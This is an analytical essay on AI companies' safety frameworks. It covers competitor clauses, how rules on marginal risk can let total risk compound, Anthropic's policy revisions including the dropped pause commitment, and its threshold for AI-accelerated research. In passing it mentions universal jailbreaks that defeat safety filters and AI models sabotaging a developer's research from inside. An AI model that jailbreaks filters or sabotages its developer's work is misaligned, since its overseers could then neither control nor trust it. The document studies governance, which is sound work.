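Outsiders may have much less to check when Anthropic decides that no report is necessary. Its policy requires it to publish an analysis when it determines that a new model is significantly more capable than those it has analysed. If it decides that the model is not, the policy does not require it to publish its reasons at that point. The next Risk Report may cover the model if Anthropic has released it, but the company can leave out an internal model if it judges that the model's risks are not significantly greater. If that judgement is wrong, outsiders will not have the document in which they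 might have found the error.

When OpenAI accepts residual risk, it leaves a record that is harder for outsiders to use. Under its framework, OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally and publishes its own reasoning for a release, which it may summarise or redact. It does not promise to publish what the group recommended. If leadership released a model against the group's advice, OpenAI could publish leadership's reasons without mentioning the disagreement. The board could find out, as could an employee who asked for a summary of the recommendation, but a customer or legislator could not tell from the published account that leadership had overridden the group.

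## Exceptions that depend on what competitors do

A company's leaders may also consider what other companies are doing when they decide whether to accept a risk. A competitor clause is a part of a safety framework that sets or relaxes a company's duties according to how rival developers behave.

These clauses rely on a distinction between absolute and marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe. Its marginal risk is how much releasing it raises the chance of a catastrophe, given what other developers have already released. Suppose a company's model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and so could a rival's model that anyone can download. The absolute risk from the company's model is high, but its marginal risk may be close to zero, because a novice who was denied access to it could use the rival's model instead.

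### How companies word the exception

In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

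Anthropic attached this footnote to a sentence about amending the policy, which suggests that the board would have had to approve the lower safeguards. But the footnote did not require Anthropic to confirm what the rival had done, and it did not limit how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Anthropic dropped the clause in February 2026. It needed an exception less by then, because it had moved its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

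OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, of a sentence in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause in OpenAI's framework is stricter than that sentence. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards for that danger only if it

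- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions, where none of these conditions apply. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. It could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because a rival had already made a danger common, and OpenAI would not have to announce an exception. Including rivals' current models in the baseline could also let risk creep upward, which OpenAI's biology threshold guards against by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

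OpenAI is rewriting its framework, but the latest published version still contains the clause. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It prohibits deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for what competitors do.

Google DeepMind and Meta brought competitors into their 2025 frameworks less visibly. Google DeepMind considers a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable one of its threat scenarios, so the comparison is part of the threshold. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could correctly say, on a strict reading, that its model was not unique because the other one existed. Neither company would then count the danger they had created together.

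### Anthropic's three scenarios

Since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic has listed its commitments about competitors in Appendix A. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
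| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

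Appendix A requires no delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, when a careless rival is close behind. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second does not apply if even one competitor cannot make a strong argument for safety, however careful the others are.

Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement. But its duties to delay begin only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. OpenAI, by contrast, needs rigorous confirmation before it may relax its safeguards. Most companies know little about their rivals' unreleased models. A company in that position would have to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause but could go ahead under Anthropic's.

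Under the first duty, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it may resume as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay itself shrinks that lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed a year to build a strong argument for safety, it could stop for about four months, continue without the argument, and still have kept its promise.

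Anthropic would break the promise if it had clear evidence of a lead and released a highly capable model without a strong argument that the risk was contained. Establishing this would require knowing what Anthropic believed about its rivals. A board member or an employee who had seen the company's analysis of its rivals might know, but the public could not, because Appendix A does not require Anthropic to announce whether it thinks a scenario applies.

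Outsiders have a better chance of showing a breach in the second scenario, because rivals can help bring it about. If every competitor published its argument for safety and independent experts found the arguments strong, Anthropic could hardly claim to lack strong evidence. It would then be in breach if it went ahead with protections it knew were weaker. An evaluator that works inside several companies, as METR does, would be well placed to compare them if its confidentiality agreements allowed it. The third scenario would occur only if Anthropic ignored a better, affordable safeguard or made just a token effort to match it.

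Part of the first scenario may already apply. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Anthropic might therefore count as a company that "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, but it would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop one.

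Anthropic can do more than Appendix A requires. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases if this would make its models safer. This is some evidence of the company's intentions, but Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still have done what it said.

### How small increases add up

Suppose every AI company adopts the rule that a release may add no more than 10% to the total risk existing at the time. Each release can then multiply the total by 1.1, and after eight releases the total has grown by a factor of

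1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14.

If the risk of a catastrophe started at 1% a year, it is now about 2.14%. Four companies releasing two models a year each would reach this figure in one year and about 4.6% in two. No company has broken its rule, and each can truthfully say that its own releases made little difference.

The rule also becomes more permissive as the total risk rises. It allows the first release to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk but allows the eighth to add almost 0.2, because the limit is 10% of the current total. Companies could instead measure every increase against the original 1%. The yearly risk would then grow more slowly, reaching 1.8% after eight releases. A cap on the total would stop the growth, but companies would need a way to divide the remaining allowance, because the first to release could otherwise use all of it.

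Real risks may not compound like this, because new models often replace old ones and better safeguards can reduce the total. No company has published a 10% rule. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, which could be stricter or looser than 10%. But OpenAI applies this test to each adjustment, and its clause does not require it to add up the effects of several.

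Anthropic's policy offers some protection here because it requires the company to assess, in each Risk Report, the absolute risk that remains from each threat. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. A reader of successive reports could notice the risk rising, if Anthropic had estimated it well.

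### The argument for looking at rivals

Defenders of these clauses argue that a company can increase the total risk by keeping its own risk low. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one share the market, and together they create a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe. The careful developer then pauses, so it creates no risk from new models. But its customers and some of its researchers move to the careless one, which uses the extra money to train larger models with weak safeguards, and the total risk rises to 5%.

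Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, which requires good models. On this view, keeping a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do could make a catastrophe more likely.

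The argument is stronger if developers' choices make a large difference to how dangerous AI is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says they do. Whether somebody can misuse a model depends on what safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them, and whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it. If this is right, it matters a great deal which company is ahead.

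Amodei also calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require such an agreement.

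Yet Lifland's own plan also depends on what competitors do. If the negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei therefore both accept that rivals' behaviour can justify going ahead, but they disagree about how much must happen first.

A company also deserves some credit for announcing an exception before it needs one. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic stated its commitment in the opening sentence and the exception in footnote 17.

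### Why almost any company could say the same

A company in almost any competitive market could make this argument. The owner of a fishing boat can say that if she leaves the fish in the sea, less scrupulous owners will catch them with more destructive nets. She may be right, but every other owner can say the same, and if they all act on it, there will be no fish left.

The argument holds only if the rival is close enough to overtake and is less careful. A six-month pause would not give the lead to a company that is two years behind. Companies are also poor judges of who is more careful. If four companies each believe they are more careful than the other three, at least three are wrong. A company that doesn't have to give evidence for both conditions can use the exception to excuse any release, much as a scientist can use an untestable ad hoc hypothesis to excuse any failed prediction.

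Rivals also respond to what a company does. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as comparing its own risks with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But if its release pushes a rival to launch earlier with less testing, some of the rival's risk was avoidable and should count towards the release's marginal risk. A pause might persuade other companies to slow down or governments to act. These effects are hard to predict, and a company that treats its rivals' plans as fixed will leave them out of its estimate.

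Another difficulty is that Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of a situation it feared. It wrote in February 2026, and again in July, that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the company as abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, on the grounds that competition made the commitment unhelpful. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies only after a rival has acted.

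None of this shows the argument is false for AI. In other industries, governments often deal with the same problem by imposing one rule on everyone, and Anthropic agrees that this would probably be best. It wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until that happens, a company that cites its rivals' behaviour to justify an exception can at least show that the facts support its claim.

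### Which exceptions outsiders could check

OpenAI's formal clause is the easiest for outsiders to check. If testers found that the company had weakened a filter because of a rival and said nothing, it would have broken the requirement to acknowledge the change. They could also test whether its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's. If they sent the same 1,000 dangerous requests to both companies' models, and OpenAI's filter blocked 920 while the rival's blocked 950, that would be good evidence of a breach. OpenAI could still argue that its account checks or monitoring made up the difference. Outsiders would find it much harder to compare the two companies' security against theft.

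The requirement to remain more protective than the rival also limits how far standards can fall, because two companies with such a clause could not keep undercutting each other. But if a third company had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs to just above that company's level, as long as they judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's rules on marginal risk require more paperwork but set no minimum level of protection. If the company determines that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, its Risk Report must cover

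- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors',
- how the comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits come from continuing, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Readers could see if one of these was missing, and they could check some of the claims later. If Anthropic wrote that a rival would release an equally dangerous model within three months, and a year passed without one, Anthropic's reason for going ahead would look much weaker.

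The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the comparison plays a "major role", so Anthropic could rely "partly" on its competitors' behaviour, publish the analysis, and go ahead on the authority of its two executives. Both requirements also depend on Anthropic's own judgements of whether industry-wide risk is high and how much the comparison mattered.

A company that compares itself with rivals as part of an ordinary judgement may leave no sign that it has done so. OpenAI can count the baseline risk from other models without saying how much this affected its decision. Under Meta's test, a rival's release could keep a model below the threshold, so Meta would have no exception to announce. Readers would know that the model had not crossed the threshold, but not whether this was because it was harmless or because a rival had released one first.

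## When a company rewrites its framework

A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can publish a new version of its framework without it. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. Revision alone is not a sign of bad faith, because the companies said they expected to learn as they went. Lakatos also expected scientists to keep changing their theories, and he judged each new version by whether it kept what was sound in the old one and predicted something new. We can judge a revised promise by comparing what would count as breaking it with what would have counted as breaking the old one.

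Let V₁ be the set of events that would violate the old version of the framework and V₂ the set that would violate the new one. Then V₂ ∖ V₁ is what the company has newly ruled out, and V₁ ∖ V₂ is what it has newly allowed. If it has newly allowed something and ruled out nothing new, the revision is purely content-reducing. Most revisions add some restrictions and remove others, so someone has to judge which changes matter more. Ten new duties to publish documents might not make up for the loss of one duty to hold back a dangerous model.

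The timing of the change also matters. A company that changes a commitment well before it takes effect may have found a flaw in it, but one that does so at the last minute probably can't meet it. If the company publishes its reason for the change, other people can check it. Most reasons include a prediction, for example that some danger is smaller than the company had thought, and later events may show whether the prediction was right. Lakatos similarly wanted observation to confirm some of a theory's new predictions.

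### Anthropic's eight revisions

The table compares each version with the one before it, using GovAI's comparison of the versions and the changelog at the end of Anthropic's policy.

| Version | Newly required or ruled out | Newly allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A threshold for speeding up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Six months between full tests, up from three; a wider exception for rivals' behaviour | Mixed, mostly looser |
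| 2.1 (March 2025) | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; a review of all thresholds at each safeguard upgrade | Reaching one safety level before defining the tests for the next | Mixed |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Nothing | Security that cannot stop certain insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover the riskiest internal models | Going ahead without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Weaker on conduct, stronger on disclosure |
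| 3.1 (April 2026) | Little | Little, apart from a reworded research threshold | Depends on that threshold |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Refusing an outside review that the trust requests | Nothing | Stronger |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Little | Some help with new biological weapons that falls outside a narrower threshold | Clearer but narrower |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Hiding the existence of a redaction | Showing the full Risk Report to fewer staff; leaving out the last 30 days | Mixed |

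Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, needed stronger safeguards. It also doubled the time between full tests, saying that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic gave it just after missing the old deadline.

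Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework made it easier for the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival, but Anthropic left this out of its list of the most notable changes. GovAI notes that version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was merely careless.

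On March 31, 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework removed a promise that was about to fall due. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. All its models were then at ASL-2, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May. Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise was that dangerous capabilities do not come naturally grouped in levels. Version 2.1 also described two more advanced capability thresholds, which partly fulfilled the promise. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. That commitment is much easier to keep, because a company can reconsider a list and leave it unchanged.

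### The insider change of May 2025

The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect a model's weights from theft. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would evaluate whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers". Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders Anthropic expressly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee secretly working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no link to a state. Anthropic first applied the standard later that month.

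Suppose an engineer copies the weights and sells them to a criminal gang. Under version 2.1, an auditor could have said that the company's security did not meet the standard if it could not have stopped her. Under version 2.2, the auditor would also have to judge how sophisticated she was, and if she was very sophisticated, her theft would no longer count against the company. Version 2.2 ruled out nothing new, and it is the only one of the eight revisions that was purely content-reducing.

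Anthropic gave a reason for each of the dangers that called for the standard. It argued that biological weapons would become a serious threat only if large numbers of people had access to a model without filters. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the filters on many questions, than through theft, so the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. With automated research, the company was mainly worried about models sabotaging its work from inside, which did not require theft.

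These reasons are only partly convincing. A single employee who posted the weights online would let anyone with suitable hardware run the model without filters. Anthropic could still be right if such a theft is far less likely than a universal jailbreak, but it gave no estimate of either likelihood. The argument about automated research is also odd. If theft had little to do with that danger, it is unclear why version 2.2 still required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which guards against theft, for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job.

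Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic needed the change in order to say that it met the standard. If its security could already have stopped these insiders, it would have lost nothing by leaving the standard alone. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the policy's summary still included a promise about "non-state attackers", a phrase that covers an engineer acting alone.

Anthropic has still addressed the threat from insiders. In October 2024, in non-binding notes on its plans, it described a programme to detect insider threats and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights. Its current policy goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once models can automate AI research, companies should restrain even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, though Anthropic does not commit to doing this alone.

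The change therefore did badly on timing and content, but somewhat better on openness. It probably won't be clear soon whether Anthropic's prediction was right. Insider theft of this kind would be rare even at a company with poor security, so a few years without a theft would be weak evidence.

### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic stated its pause commitment most plainly in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz. In that version, the company promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safety procedures could not keep pace. Version 2.2 still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 has no such commitment. Anthropic may now proceed with a model it considers high-risk if it explains why the benefits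 justify the risk, subject to its limited duties about competitors.

Version 3.0 also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by state-level attackers, into the recommendations for the industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new version, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers. It also removed cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. GovAI found no explanation for these removals.

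In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of public safety goals, and it added a category for models that might sabotage the company's own work. It would break its policy if, for example, a report omitted a model that it uses for large-scale autonomous research. Nearly everything it added is about disclosure, whereas the most important provision it removed governed the company's other actions. The policy now has more conditions that Anthropic could breach, but none of the new ones would keep a dangerous model from being trained.

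Anthropic's record on timing is fairly good here. It said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was not excusing something it had already done. But version 3.0 also deleted the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, two weeks after Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. This ended the company's duty to explain how it had reduced the risks of models that crossed the threshold. Anthropic probably did not write version 3.0 to exempt Opus 4.6 from this duty. Drake Thomas, who works at the company, has said that staff were discussing a policy of this kind as early as January 2025. But that means Anthropic was already considering whether to drop its old commitment when it published version 2.2, which states that commitment in its first sentence.

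### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by arguing that rigid commitments can push a company towards the wrong actions. He credits the old policy with some success. Anthropic needed help from many departments with other priorities to make its models hard to jailbreak, and he thinks the company would not have managed it without the requirement. That goal was difficult but achievable. But the safeguards that people expected at higher levels included protection against theft by state-backed programmes, which he sees no way to achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it would amount to a pause. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security "currently not possible".

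GovAI points out that the old rule gave staff a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the finding would have imposed enormous costs on the company. That incentive can lead people to interpret the evidence generously, so a strict rule can forbid less in practice than it does on paper. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic can describe risks more honestly now that an unwelcome finding no longer forces it to stop. But such a finding is also less useful now, because Anthropic's policy would not automatically require any action if the company reported that the risk from its models was high.

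Anthropic could also have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. Delta makes a similar move in Lakatos's classroom when he keeps the formula by changing what "polyhedron" means. This would have been less honest than openly deleting a rule, because readers can at least see a deletion. Anthropic says it rejected the option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

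Many of the critics do not say that Anthropic should have kept the rule. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thinks the company should face consequences for breaking a promise it had benefited from. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the text set clear conditions, and that he never claimed they would not change.

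Karnofsky is right that the old policy always contained an exception for rivals' behaviour. Version 1.0 confined it to extreme emergencies, so readers were right to see that version as very nearly unconditional, but the footnote in version 2.2 rules out the same reading there. Neither exception explains what happened in 2026, because Anthropic changed the policy without invoking one, before the conditions for doing so had arisen.

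Thomas prefers the new policy to the old ones but accepts much of the criticism. He says the text of version 1.0 and statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments. He calls this poor judgement and says he was among those at fault. He also agrees that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. So some people may have joined Anthropic, or defended it to others, partly because of what it had said it would do.

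Mowshowitz concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That goes too far, because an outsider could show that Anthropic had missed a deadline for a Risk Report. His conclusion is closer to the truth about commitments to stop. He welcomes the company's honesty in announcing the change in advance, but expects the change to make future promises less credible, including promises between companies and governments.

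GovAI also disliked the new version at first but later changed its mind. In its view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which the company thought would leave it behind its rivals. It could keep the commitment and use the exception in it, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in exchange, which GovAI prefers. GovAI still thinks that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn much more attention than admitting the danger in a Risk Report. It also suggests that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

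This is a good argument for being honest about a rule the company would not have followed. Whether the company should have changed the rule to one it could follow is a separate question. Anthropic might have kept a narrower promise to stop, limited to the dangers it could do something about within a few months. Karnofsky considered promising to pause in specified circumstances but rejected the idea because he had very little confidence that anyone could define the right circumstances in advance.

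### What has happened since

The Risk Reports have turned out better than some critics expected. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded its February verdict. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted he had been wrong to be sceptical, because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. But a duty to publish does not guarantee good reasoning, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* showed for the February report.

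By October 2026, Anthropic had completed some of the public goals in its roadmap, postponed part of one and retired another, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

On November 30, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Whether this pause qualifies will depend on how long it lasts.

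The pause is evidence that Anthropic can hold back without a rule requiring it to. It also weakens the suggestion that a company in its position would always lose too much by stopping alone, although a pause of weeks or months sets a company back much less than the years that Karnofsky feared. But Anthropic chose when to begin the pause and can choose when to end it. If it had kept releasing models in December, nobody could have pointed to a rule in its framework that it had broken.

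The four smaller revisions since February have gone in different directions. Version 3.2 is the best because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and removed nothing. The trust had not used this power for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological weapons more precise by tying it to whether a model could replace scarce experts. Anthropic said this matched the danger it had in mind. Mowshowitz worries that the new threshold leaves out other routes to the same result. Under version 2.2, a model that substantially accelerated a state programme's existing work might have crossed the equivalent threshold without replacing any experts.

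Version 3.4 introduced a coverage date up to 30 days before a Risk Report comes out. Anthropic said this was to avoid last-minute additions to a long document, which is sensible enough. A model released the day after the coverage date could wait nearly seven months to appear in a report, since the next one may be six months away. However, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it determines that the model is significantly more capable. Anthropic also reworded its research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

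### Whether a right to amend empties a promise

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, as its defenders point out. If a company can change a promise whenever it likes, the promise might seem empty.

A company that releases a model its policy forbids has broken the policy, even if it amends the policy the next day, but it has not broken the policy if it makes the amendment before the release. So even a policy that the company can amend commits it to changing the text publicly before it releases the model. This gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object, but it is a much weaker promise than one not to release the model.

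The easier a framework is to amend, the less it constrains the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The same two executives also approve Risk Reports and decide whether to go ahead with models. Anthropic must record what has changed and publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice. The main deterrent to amending the framework is damage to the company's reputation. The reaction to version 3.0 shows that this damage is real, but the company was willing to accept it.

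Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. He wants a higher bar for doing so, especially when a company changes a rule because of something about to happen. He now expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, its developer will move the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, companies decide what to do mainly by their own judgement, and the text of their frameworks mostly records it.

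When a company reserves the right to revise its framework, the wording can also allow bigger changes than the spirit does. Calling the framework a "living document" suggests that the company will adjust its tests and safeguards as it learns. Mowshowitz and others think the term is a misleading description of ending the pause commitment, since many readers saw that commitment as the purpose of the policy. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change radically. The wording allowed either reading, and Anthropic did little to correct people who took the stronger one.

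### Changes at xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Companies can weaken a framework with much smaller edits. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in some of its commitments. Nothing can break a commitment worded with "may", so V became empty for the affected sentences. Whatever else xAI changed in the document, this edit only reduced the framework's content. xAI had labelled the February document a draft, so it could say that it had not yet promised anything, but someone who had read the draft and then skimmed the final version could easily have missed the difference.

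In 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from its framework's threshold for automated research. Version 2.0 referred to AI progress accelerating to "2x" its rate in 2020–2024, but version 3.0 includes neither the figure nor the years. If AI systems helped raise the pace of progress to two and a half times that rate, Google DeepMind would have found it hard to deny under version 2.0 that this was the acceleration it had described, whereas under version 3.0 it could argue about how much acceleration is substantial.

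The years mattered as well as the figure, because without a fixed starting point a company can compare each year with the one before. If progress sped up by 30% a year, no single year would look dramatic, but after three years the pace would be 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times the original. Google DeepMind might have had a good reason for the change, since there is no agreed measure of AI progress, but it could have kept the number as an example and said it was rough. Version 3.0 made the research threshold harder to fail, although it also added a threshold for models that manipulate people.

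Anthropic also rewrote its research threshold several times and kept a factor of two throughout 2026. Its changelog is far from complete, as the exception for rivals shows, but it explains some changes, so readers can dispute the company's reasons instead of guessing at them.

OpenAI has not published a new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so there is no rewrite to compare with the old text yet. It announced one after the Hugging Face incident and then, while the old text was still in force, placed a model at its Critical level for the first time. The new version will be revealing because OpenAI now knows how burdensome that level's requirements are. If it still requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, OpenAI will have kept the rule despite that burden. If it raises the threshold or drops the requirement, OpenAI will need to explain what it learned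 from Astra that justified the change.

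## A threshold put to the test: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic in 2026

In a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold includes a number, a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so it should be easier to apply than one that depends on "significant" help. Anthropic and METR had spent months trying to measure the speedup, and both estimated it at slightly less than a factor of two.

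### What has to double

Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI models help build better models, which then help even more. It thinks this could bring on all the other dangers its policy covers very quickly. Anthropic added a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" to the policy in March 2025 and reworded that threshold in April and July 2026.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other concerns the pace of progress, and has three conditions:

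- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it could lead to even greater acceleration.

In July, Anthropic made the second route harder. Progress now also has to be twice as fast as in the fastest period of at least three model generations that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. Further acceleration now has to be likely rather than just possible.

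Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Good ideas have become harder to find, so the models would now improve by only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI they improve by 12. The company has doubled its rate of progress under the April wording, which compares 12 with the 6 expected without AI, but not under the July wording, which compares 12 with the company's earlier best of 10.

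Anthropic explained that the threshold should mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at a steady pace. That is a sensible reason, but Anthropic narrowed the threshold five weeks before publishing a report that placed the company just below it. Outsiders would need to see the company's rate of progress compared with both baselines to know whether the new wording affected the result.

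### Why faster researchers are not enough

Anthropic points out in a footnote that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a company triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. To double its rate of progress, the company would have to make two years' worth of these gains in one year, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

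If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3³, the company needs three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen its unredacted findings. She assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast to triple algorithmic progress. Because the uncertainties are large, she gives a range of four to nine times. She thinks the required speedup may now be about ten times, since researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

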